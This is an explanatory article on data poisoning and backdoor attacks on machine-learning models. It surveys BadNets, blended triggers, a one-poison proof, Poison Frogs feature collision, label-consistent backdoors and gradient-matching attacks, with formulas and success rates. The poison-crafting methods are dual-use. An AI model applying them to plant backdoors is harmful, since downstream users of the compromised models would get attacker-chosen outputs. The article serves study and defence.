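# Backdoors and data poisoning in machine-learning models

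## What data poisoning and backdoors are

Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a machine-learning model learns from so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that makes it give an output the attacker picked in advance (the payload) when a chosen pattern (the trigger) appears in the input. On other inputs, the model works normally. Some papers call a backdoor a "trojan". Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but someone with access to a model's files can write one directly into them, and much poisoning involves no trigger.

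Data poisoning predates deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Crude versions have also happened outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, includes the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its conversations with users.

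Poisoning differs from two attacks that don't interfere with training. An adversarial example is an input the attacker alters slightly at the time of use so that a model trained without tampering gets it wrong. In prompt injection, the attacker adds instructions to the text a language model reads, either by typing them in or by hiding them in a document the system will fetch.

### Training with bad examples

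Take a model $f_\theta$ that sorts images into classes. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its parameters, often many millions of numbers. Training starts from $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ (a photograph) with a label $y_i$ ("stop sign"). A loss function $\ell$ scores each answer: near zero when the model is right, large when it is confidently wrong. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

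$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Nothing in this formula separates an honest example from a planted one. If an attacker controls a share $p$ of the examples, the average splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta)=(1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+p\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on the clean examples and $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the average loss on the poisoned ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) splits the loss the same way but without the weights $1-p$ and $p$, and describes training on such data as learning two tasks at once.

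A model can learn a backdoor even when $p$ is only 1%. The small weight of the poisoned term matters most when the two terms conflict, and for a backdoor they hardly do. The poisoned examples carry a pattern that the clean ones lack, so a single set of parameters can make both losses small. Large networks have enough capacity to do this. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that such networks can memorise poisoned samples without doing significantly worse on ordinary ones.

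The backdoor task is also easy to learn. A model needs many varied photographs to learn to recognise a truck from any angle, but only a few to learn that a small square means "truck". Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. In all nine cases the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. When they varied the share of poisoned images, four of six attacks still succeeded nearly every time at 0.5%.

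A defender can look for how quickly the model learns poisoned examples, but simply discarding the examples it learns fastest did not work. Some poisoned images keep a high loss and so stay in the data, and a few of the attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

### What the attacker wants

One possible aim is to make the model worse in general. The literature calls this availability or indiscriminate poisoning. The attacker looks for poisoned data $D_p$ that, once the victim has trained on it together with the clean data $D$, gives the highest loss on a set $V$ of clean test cases:

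$$\max_{D_p}\ L(V,\theta^{*})\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta} L(D\cup D_p,\theta)$$

This is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another. To score a candidate poison, the attacker has to work out how training on it would change the victim's model.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) gave an early description of this form of poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. Their attack copies a real example from one class and gives the copy the other class's label. It retrains the classifier with this point included, computes the direction in which a small shift of the point would most increase the validation loss, moves the point that way, and repeats until the loss stops increasing. This direction can be computed because the classifier's solution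 changes smoothly as the point moves, at least while the same training points define the margin.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images per run. In their illustrative runs, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The image was mislabelled from the start, so the increase shows that optimising it did far more damage than the wrong label alone. Over repeated runs, the error grew steadily with the share of attack points but varied a good deal, which they attributed to the small datasets. They also assumed that the attacker knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic. A real attacker might collect similar data and work on a stand-in, or surrogate.

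The approach has been hard to apply to deep networks, where the nested problem takes far more computation to solve. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes attacks that lower the accuracy of deep networks, but they alter a large fraction of the training set, and the survey leaves open whether such attacks could do serious damage in practice.

Other attackers want the model to stay accurate and fail only on inputs of their choosing. In targeted poisoning, the model misreads one particular stop sign as a speed limit and reads the rest correctly. The poison now has to serve two goals, low loss on ordinary inputs and low loss on the chosen inputs when these carry the attacker's labels:

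$$\min_{D_p}\ L(V,\theta^{*})+L(V_t,\theta^{*})$$

$V_t$ is the set of chosen inputs with the labels the attacker wants for them, and $\theta^{*}$ is again the result of the victim's training. The attacker does not alter the stop sign itself, which helps if they have no access to it. But they usually have to know the target beforehand, and poison tuned to one image will not normally work on another image of the same class.

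A backdoor removes that restriction. Let $T(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added. The attacker plants training examples of the form $(T(x), y_{\text{target}})$, and the model learns to output $y_{\text{target}}$ whenever the trigger is present. The backdoor then works even on stop signs that nobody had photographed before training, but someone must get the trigger into the model's input later on. The trigger may be a patch in a corner, as in the BadNets experiment of 2017, a faint pattern over the whole image, or an everyday object such as a pair of sunglasses.

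### Labels, encoders and feature space

A person who looks through the training data can catch a dirty-label example, such as a picture of a stop sign labeled "speed limit", by comparing the picture with the label. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) points out that making the trigger invisible does not prevent this, because the label is still wrong. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned example has a label that looks right to a person.

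Clean-label attacks suit attackers who do not control the labelling. For instance, someone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, but antivirus software will label it. Vassilev and colleagues regard this as the more realistic setting for backdoors, and add that clean-label attacks typically require more poisoned examples.

A correctly labelled picture can do harm because of how a network represents its input. Most of the network acts as an encoder, a function $\phi$ that turns an image into a list of numbers, which is a point in feature space. A small classifier $g$ at the end divides this space into classes, so the whole network is $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$. A change of pixels too slight to notice can move an image a long way in feature space, so a picture correctly labelled "cat" may lie among the truck images there. Training on that picture then shifts the boundary around the truck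 class.

An attacker who knows the encoder can work out in advance how it will represent a doctored image. This is most useful against fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) when the victim leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only the classifier on top. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to use a surrogate model and hope that the effect transfers to the victim's model.

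### Where the attacker sits

How much an attacker can do depends on which part of the process they control. In their survey, Li and colleagues distinguish three situations, in which the victim uses someone else's data, training service or finished model.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker controls | What the attacker cannot change | What the defender can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies some of the data | The planted examples, and sometimes their labels | Model design, training procedure, later handling of inputs | Clean the data, change the training, examine or repair the model, screen inputs |
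| Runs the training | The data actually used and the training procedure | Model design (the customer would notice), later handling of inputs | Examine the returned model, fine-tune it on a small clean dataset, screen inputs |
| Hands over finished weights | Data, training, design and the weights themselves | Later handling of inputs | Repair the model if its files are available, screen inputs |

Attacks from a higher row also work in the rows below it, because the attacker in those rows can do everything the data supplier can and more. Defences carry over in the opposite direction, so a company that trained the model itself can also use a defence that needs only the finished weights. A customer who reaches the model only through an online interface is worst off, because they have no files to repair and can adjust only the inputs.

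An attacker's position also limits which aims are practical. Someone who trains a model for a customer gains little by lowering its accuracy, because the customer will test it and send it back. Cinà and colleagues mention "sponge" poisoning as a way around this, since it slows the model down without changing its answers. A supplier of finished weights need not poison any data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that edit the stored parameters directly, which a search of the training data would not detect.

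Many practitioners use models that other people trained. In a survey reported in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% of practitioners said they fine-tune third-party models, and only 24.3% said they use no third-party models. These answers show how often attackers have an opportunity to supply a backdoored model, but not how many of the downloaded models had a backdoor.

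### Measuring an attack, and why accuracy tests miss it

Researchers describe most experiments in this field with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without a trigger, that the model gets right. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

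Suppose a company trains a classifier for ten kinds of road sign on 10,000 images, 1,000 of each kind. An attacker adds a small green dot to 100 images of signs other than speed limits and changes their labels to "speed limit". The poisoning rate is 100 / 10,000, or 1%, but the poisoned images make up about 9% of the "speed limit" class, which now holds 1,100 images. Papers calculate the rate from different totals, so it means little unless the reader knows which total was used.

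The company tests the model on 1,000 fresh images, 100 of each kind. The model gets 950 right, for a clean accuracy of 95%. Without the poison it might have got 952. To measure the ASR, the attacker takes the 900 test images that do not show a speed limit, adds the dot to each, and counts how often the model answers "speed limit". If it does so 882 times, the ASR is 98%. The attacker excludes the other 100 images because "speed limit" is the correct answer for them. Including them would give even a model without a backdoor an ASR of about 10%.

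The company sees only the 95% clean accuracy. Two more errors in 1,000 images are no warning, since chance alone moves the result of a test this size by about 0.7 percentage points. If one image with a green dot had ended up in the test set, it would have lowered the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Testing on 100,000 clean images wouldn't help either, because none of them would contain a green dot. Clean accuracy is measured on ordinary inputs and the ASR on inputs with the trigger, so clean accuracy can be excellent whatever the ASR is. Measuring the ASR requires the trigger, which normally only the attacker knows.

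Vassilev and colleagues say that routine monitoring of a model's performance usually reveals poisoning that lowers its overall accuracy. Such monitoring mostly misses targeted poisoning, because misreading a single stop sign barely changes the average, and the test set may not include that sign.

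## A sticker on a stop sign: the BadNets experiment

In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg at New York University trained a network that read ordinary road signs about as well as an honestly trained one, but mistook a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Their paper, *BadNets*, considers a customer who sends a network design and training data to an outside trainer. The trainer returns the finished weights, and the customer accepts them if the network does well enough on a private set of test images. The trainer can do anything during training but has to keep to the customer's design.

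Without that restriction, the trainer could easily add a second network that detects the trigger and switches the answer. Gu and colleagues tested whether training on poisoned data could put the same behaviour into the weights of the network the customer had ordered, and it did in every case they tried.

### Digits with a bright pixel

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and two fully connected layers, which combine the results into an answer. Trained on clean data, it got 99.5% of the digits right. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They first checked that this corner was dark in all the ordinary images.

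To poison the data, the BadNets researchers picked training images at random and added a copy of each with the trigger and a false label. In some runs they also had to change training settings, such as the step size, to get the training error to settle, which someone who only supplies data could not have done.

In one set of attacks, Gu and colleagues used the pixel to make the network read one chosen digit as another, and they tested all 90 combinations. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of the test images with the pixel, an attack success rate of at least 99.91%. The error on clean images was between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for a network trained without the backdoor. They also tried a harder rule, in which the network reads every digit with the trigger as the next one up, so the output depends on the digit as well as the trigger. This attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images,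 and the error on clean images was 0.48%.

In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues report results for training sets with 10%, 33% and 50% poisoned images. As the share rose, the attack failed less often, but the network made more mistakes on clean images. The attack worked even at 10%, the lowest share they report. That is still a large share, but it is not much of a problem for this attacker, who trains the network and never has to show the customer the added images.

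### Stickers on road signs

The second experiment used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs and Faster R-CNN, a network that locates objects in a picture and then classifies them. The network labeled each sign as a stop, speed limit or warning sign. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They digitally pasted the trigger, scaled to the size of the sign, onto the lower part of stop signs in the training images and changed the label to "speed limit". They give no poisoning rate for this experiment.

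| Test result (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean accuracy, stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean accuracy, speed limits | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean accuracy, warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| ASR: stop signs with trigger read as speed limits | not measured | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

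Gu and colleagues conclude that all three backdoored networks would pass a customer's tests. That is fair for average accuracy, but less so for accuracy on individual classes. Accuracy on speed limit signs fell in all three networks, and by 12 percentage points in the one with the bomb trigger. A customer who checked each class might well have rejected that network.

They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, although its training images contained only digital stickers. One photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often. Abbasi and colleagues report that later studies with sunglasses, T-shirts and stickers found such triggers highly effective in many conditions, but that their effectiveness depended on the object's placement, the camera's viewpoint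 and the image quality.

In another version of the attack, which aimed to cause any misclassification, the poisoned signs got random wrong labels. The resulting network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with a yellow square. A network trained on clean data correctly classified 82.0% of such signs and 90.0% of signs without the square, so the sticker alone explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

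Gu and colleagues also examined the last convolutional layer of this network and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present.

### From American signs to Swedish ones

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning for a new task (transfer learning). They simulated a user who downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which are sorted into five classes instead of three. The user keeps the convolutional layers and trains the three fully connected layers from scratch, using only clean Swedish images.

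The adapted network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than one built from a US network without the backdoor (72.7%). With the trigger on the signs, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network still reached 70.2%. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, in which the attacker could make mistakes more likely but could no longer choose the answer.

This happens because the sticker neurons sit in the layers the user kept. Gu and colleagues confirmed that these neurons still responded to the trigger in the Swedish network. Clean Swedish signs barely activate them, so the new training has little effect on the connections leading out of them. When a sticker appears, the neurons send a strong signal through these largely unadjusted connections.

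An attacker can make this signal stronger before publishing the model. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights going into the sticker neurons by a factor $k$ and repeated the adaptation:

| Swedish network built from | Accuracy, clean signs (%) | Accuracy, signs with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| The same, $k=10$ | 71.3 | 49.7 |
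| The same, $k=20$ | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| The same, $k=100$ | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a 25% drop in accuracy for the Swedish network. This refers to the strengthened version with $k=20$, which scores 25 points lower than the honest network on signs with the trigger. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but their results imply a drop of 4.4 points compared with the honest network. Without strengthening, the network's accuracy is about 13 points lower on signs with the trigger than on clean signs.

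The test also favoured the attacker, because the user left the convolutional layers unchanged. Retraining those layers too might have weakened the sticker neurons, but Gu and colleagues did not test this. Later attackers designed backdoors for reused models from the start. Abbasi and colleagues describe BadEncoder (2022), in which the attacker publishes a compromised encoder and the classifiers that other people build on it inherit the backdoor.

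The attack works only if someone downloads the backdoored model, so Gu and colleagues examined two popular sources of the time. In the Caffe Model Zoo, 20 of 27 model pages listed no hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets users check that a file has not changed. One well-known model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. The Keras library did list hashes, but a bug kept its download function from checking them, so it accepted even a hash of all zeros. Gu and colleagues recommended that authors sign their models digitally, as software publishers do. This stops a third party from swapping the file, but does not help if the author is the attacker. They also noted that the defences published by then, including Neural Cleanse, did not deal with backdoors passed on through transfer learning.

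### Fainter triggers and fewer images

The BadNets attacker runs the training and uses a trigger that anyone can see. In the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, described a weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only secretly add a few images. In their example, a company uses face recognition to open doors, and a dishonest employee on the team that collects the photographs wants to be recognized as a colleague with access to more rooms.

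The training set had about 600,000 images. Five poisoned examples (less than 0.001%) were enough for a backdoor that only had to respond to pictures similar to one particular image. A pattern that works on anyone's face needed about 50 (0.008%) for an ASR above 90%. The pattern can also be a physical object. Chen and colleagues show a pair of ordinary reading glasses that gets different wearers recognised as the target, while another pair does not.

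To make a pattern hard to notice, Chen and colleagues blended it into the whole picture. If $x$ is the photograph, $k$ the pattern and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1, the poisoned image is

$$T(x)=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,k$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a pixel of brightness 200 becomes 185 where the pattern has brightness 50. A change that small is easy to miss in one photograph, but the network can learn the pattern because it recurs in every poisoned image, always with the same label. With 115 poisoned images and a random pattern as the trigger, the ASR was above 97%, and clean accuracy stayed close to the unpoisoned model's 97.83%.

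### Why clean accuracy survives

A model with two inputs shows how one set of weights can fit both clean and poisoned examples. It computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and classifies the point as positive if the result is above zero. In the clean data, $x_1$ is either 1 or −1, the label $y$ equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ is always 0, like the corner pixel that is always dark in the digit experiment.

The attacker adds one point with $x_1=-1$, $x_2=1$ and the label $y=1$. Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors. For $n$ clean points and the poisoned one, this sum is

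$$n\,(w_1-1)^2+(-w_1+w_2-1)^2$$

Both terms are zero when $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$, so the model learns these weights. On clean points it predicts $x_1+2\cdot 0=x_1$, the same as it would without the poison. Once $x_2$ is set to 1, a point with $x_1=-1$ scores $-1+2=1$ and a point with $x_1=1$ scores 3, so the model classifies both as positive. The number of clean points makes no difference, because none of them affects $w_2$.

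Real data is usually noisier. Suppose $x_2$ is 0.1 in half of the clean points and −0.1 in the other half, regardless of $x_1$. A large $w_2$ now causes a small error on every clean point, which adds $0.01\,n\,w_2^2$ to the sum of squared errors. With 10,000 clean points, least squares gives a $w_2$ of only about 0.02, and the backdoor fails.

The attacker can make the backdoor work again with a more extreme point. If $x_2$ is 20 in both the poisoned point and the trigger, $w_2$ is about 0.08. A negative point with the trigger then scores about $-1+0.08\cdot 20=0.6$, which is positive, while clean predictions change by less than 0.01.

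In the road-sign networks, the neurons that respond only to the sticker play the same role as $x_2$. They are inactive on clean signs, so their outgoing connections hardly affect the networks' answers on those signs. The lower accuracy on speed limit signs suggests that the separation was incomplete.

### A proof for a single poisoned example

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one extreme point can be enough for a backdoor attack even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. The proof assumes the attacker knows the learning algorithm, the number of training examples $n$, and the setting $C$, which determines how heavily training errors are penalized relative to large weights. The attacker also knows that every clean input, treated as a vector, has length at most $R$, and that the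 model's outputs on clean inputs stay between $-B$ and $B$.

The attacker picks a random direction and submits one example $x_p$ of length $r$ in that direction, labelled positive. When inputs have many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any given data point. Let $\tau$ be a small number such that, with high probability, the cosine of the angle between $x_p$ and every training point lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. For a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, the usual loss for support vector machines, the backdoor is certain to take hold in that case if

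$$r>\tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+\tfrac{4}{C}}\right)$$

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose training has finished and the model gives $x_p$ a score below 1. The hinge loss then still pushes the weights towards $x_p$, with size $Cr^2$ measured along $x_p$. The clean points can push back with at most $Cn\tau Rr$, and the penalty on large weights adds less than 1. If $r$ is above the bound, the push from the poisoned example is stronger than both together, so changing the weights would lower the loss. This contradicts the assumption that training had finished. The finished model must therefore give $x_p$ a score of at least 1.

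To use the backdoor, the attacker adds $B\,x_p$ to an input, which raises its score by at least $B$. No clean score is below $-B$, so the new score is never negative and the model classifies the input as positive.

If clean data does not use the chosen direction, $\tau$ can be zero and the condition becomes $r>1/\sqrt{C}$. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned and clean models then agree on every clean input, as in the two-input example. For other data, they show that the error on clean inputs is at most $n/(n-1)$ times the error on the poisoned mixture, which guarantees a small error only if training went well. They also prove a version for linear regression, but it requires the attacker to be able to query the finished model.

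The result extends to fully connected ReLU networks, in which each hidden layer replaces negative values with zero. Networks with two layers are the simplest case, and the current version of the proof allows more. It needs several further assumptions:

- the layers have no bias terms, which are constants that a layer normally adds to its output;
- the layers are very wide, start from random Gaussian weights, and change only slightly during training;
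- the attacker knows how quickly the network's output can change near $x_p$.

The network has no bias terms, so doubling its input doubles its output. The attacker can therefore add a large enough multiple of $x_p$ to outweigh the rest of the input. This argument does not apply as it stands to ordinary networks, which have bias terms.

The theorem can also require an extremely long poisoned example. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels each, $\tau$ is about 0.14, and the poisoned example would have to be roughly 140 times as long as the longest clean image. Peinemann and colleagues used much shorter examples in their experiments on seven datasets. One poisoned example gave an ASR of 100%, with at most a modest loss on clean data, and on three of the datasets it was no longer than the longest clean input. The trigger was often still conspicuous. On CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long as the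 longest clean image, so a simple check on pixel values might have stopped it. They did not study whether a defender would notice the attack.

Peinemann and colleagues' largest network had five hidden layers and only had to distinguish vehicles from animals. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks like those in BadNets, or the transformers behind today's language models. They consider it most relevant to very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training. The BadNets road-sign network does not fit that description well, since it developed neurons that respond specifically to the sticker.

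## Poisoned images with correct labels: the Poison Frogs attack

The poisoned stop signs in the BadNets experiment had false labels, so anyone who checked the training images could have spotted them. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) described an attack in which the poisoned images look ordinary and have the right labels. The attacker picks one target image in advance, and the trained network misclassifies it without a trigger or any other change to the image.

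In one example from the paper, a retailer wants a company's spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot change the competitor's emails, but it can send its own to people at the company, and these may end up in the filter's training data.

### Feature collision

Suppose the attacker wants a network to mistake a particular fish for a dog. They start from an ordinary picture of a dog, the base image $b$, and change it slightly until the encoder $\phi$ represents it almost exactly as it represents the target fish $t$. The poisoned image is

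$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between $x$ and the target in feature space. The second is the squared distance between $x$ and the base image in pixels. A large $\beta$ keeps the picture close to the original dog, and a small one allows a closer match to the fish's features. To find $p$, the attacker starts at $b$ and alternates between moving the features a little towards the target's and moving the pixels back towards the dog's.

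The attacker needs the victim's encoder but none of the victim's training data. Shafahi and colleagues consider this realistic because many people build on the same few published networks. Shadowcast, a later attack on vision-language models, uses the same idea.

A person labels the result "dog", but in feature space it lies among the fish. The sketch below shows how this image moves the classifier's boundary in a two-dimensional feature space. The clean training images are two dogs (D) at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) and two fish (F) at (2, 1) and (2, −1). The poisoned dog P is at (1, 3), beside the target fish T at (1.1, 2.9).

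```
clean data only           with the poison
        |   PT                        PT   /
        |                               /
D       |       F         D          /    F
        |                         /
D       |       F         D    /          F
```

On clean data, the boundary with the widest margin is the vertical line $x_1=0$, and T is on the fish side. Adding P to the training set with the label "dog" tilts the boundary by about 37 degrees to $4x_1=3x_2$. All five training images are on the correct side of the new boundary, but T is on the dog side. T is not in the training set, so fitting the training data doesn't require the boundary to keep T on the fish side. The other fish are far enough away to stay on the fish side, so clean accuracy hardly changes.

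### Retraining one layer or all of them

Shafahi and colleagues first attacked a victim who retrains only the last layer of a downloaded network. They retrained the last layer of InceptionV3, a large image classifier, to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. They ran 1,099 attacks, each on a different test image and each with a single poisoned picture, and all succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, and the decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees. The attack also worked every time when no pixel could change by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

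The setup made this easy because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible when a victim retrains the last layer.

The attack is harder when the whole network is trained. "Poison Frogs" tested this on a smaller network that had already learned CIFAR-10, training all its layers for another ten passes through the data. A single poisoned frog did not make the network mistake an airplane for a frog. Training changed the early layers rather than the decision boundary, moving the poisoned frog's features back among those of the other frogs while the airplane's stayed among those of the airplanes. Feature collision exploits a flaw in the encoder, and training the encoder on the poisoned image with its correct label repairs that flaw.

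To get around this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at 30% opacity, so that the two would share some features. They also used 50 poisoned images (0.1% of the training set) made from 50 different base images, because it is harder for a network to separate all of these from the target. About 60% of attacks then caused the network to classify a bird as a dog. Attacks that aimed to have an airplane classified as a frog succeeded 53% of the time for random targets and 70% for the airplanes the network had classified with the least confidence. The boundary again hardly moved, but this time training shifted the target's features into the wrong class along with those of the poisoned images. In a test on one airplane, the attack failed when they left out any one of the blending, the feature collision or the variety of base images.

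If the attacker does not know the encoder, two images with nearly the same features in one network may be far apart in another. The attack in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) surrounds the target with several poisoned images, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs. A straight boundary that puts all the poisoned images on the dog side also puts any weighted average of them there. This gives the attacker more room for error than placing one image exactly on the target.

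### Backdoors with correct labels

Correct labels make a backdoor difficult to plant. If a picture of a bird carries a trigger and the label "bird", the network can learn the label from the bird, so learning the trigger does little to reduce its training error. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes, even with the trigger on 25% of the images in the target class.

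Their solution was to make the poisoned images harder to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they changed the pixels slightly in the way that most increased the loss of a separately trained network. A person can still recognise the bird in the picture, but the network being trained has difficulty classifying it, so it learns the trigger instead. With 75 such images (1.5% of the target class, or 0.15% of the training set), the ASR was above 50% for half the classes, and clean accuracy did not noticeably change. Turner and colleagues also measured the network's loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed. This loss stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger.

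Turner and colleagues first used an easily visible trigger, a black-and-white patch in one corner. A fainter patch did not work with 75 poisoned images but did with 300 (0.6% of the training set). Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, a common form of data augmentation, made a trigger in one corner almost useless. They therefore put the patch in all four corners, and augmentation then increased the ASR. The attacker can also put the faint patch in the training images and use the bold one after training. In every class where the faint patch worked more than 20% of the time, the bold patch worked almost every time.

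*Narcissus*, a later attack, needs only images from the target class and unrelated public data, and poisons less than 0.05% of the training set. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) extend the approach to physical triggers and report that in some hard cases it works better than attacks with false labels.

### Matching gradients

A victim who trains from scratch starts with random parameters, so there is no trained encoder in which images could collide. Turner and colleagues had already planted backdoors in networks trained this way, and *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first clean-label attack to succeed against them without a trigger. It simulates a few steps of the victim's training and adjusts the poisoned images according to the result. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues put the computation MetaPoison needs at the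 equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data and proposed a method that needs much less.

Their starting point is an attack that would work but is easy to spot, in which the attacker adds the target $x_t$ to the training set with the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. Each training step would then change the parameters in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely. This direction is opposite to the gradient

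$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

Gradient matching produces a similar effect with correctly labelled images. The attacker takes images that really belong to the class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and adds a small change $\delta_i$ to each, so that their combined gradient $g_p=\sum_i\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)$ points in nearly the same direction as $g_t$. The attacker does this by minimising

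$$1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Their lengths do not matter here, because they vary too much over the course of training to match.

If the victim takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_p$, the loss on the target with its wrong label changes by about $-\eta\,g_t\cdot g_p$. This is negative whenever the angle between $g_t$ and $g_p$ is below 90 degrees. The two gradients therefore need to match only roughly, as long as they keep pointing in the same general direction over many steps.

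The gradients cover the parameters of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the output of the last encoder layer, so the poison can influence the encoder while it is being trained. The attacker computes the match only for the parameters of a network already trained on clean data, and nothing guarantees that it holds for the random parameters the victim starts with. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attack makes progress if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, but they assume the alignment. When they measured it on ResNet-18, a common image network, the training gradient stayed aligned with $g_t$ on average throughout training with poisoned data, but soon pointed the other way with clean data.

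On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of up to 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for *MetaPoison* and 1.25% for the Poison Frogs objective. Augmentation again reduced the success rate, from 100% to 32.5% in one test. The rate rose back to 91% when the attacker applied the same kind of random crops and flips while making the poison.

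Geiping and colleagues also poisoned ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They changed 0.05% of the images, by at most 8 per pixel, and 80% of their attacks on ResNet-18 succeeded. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, whose network they did not know, they used larger changes and tried only one target. The wrong label came first in one of five runs and was among the top five answers in all of them.

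Filters for unusual images in feature space did little better than guessing, since the poisoned images were spread out like clean ones. Differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single example has much influence, reduced the attack's success rate, but getting it below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

### The same test for every attack

These success rates come from different networks, datasets and training methods. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced several attacks in roughly their original setups, with 100 trials each, and then changed one condition at a time.

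| Success rate (%) | Poison Frogs | Label-consistent backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 92 | 86 |
| Common training method with augmentation | 51 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 80 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Encoder trained on a different dataset | 16 | 2 |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | not tested |

Some of these changes are harsher on the attacks than others. The backdoor in this test had its patch in one corner, and Turner and colleagues had already found that augmentation defeats such a trigger. They also designed the backdoor for training from scratch, not for reused encoders. The results for Poison Frogs are harder to excuse, because an attacker will rarely know exactly which photograph of an object the model will be given, and just flipping the target image stopped most attacks. The limit on pixel changes also matters, because without it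 some of the poisoned images were not clean, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

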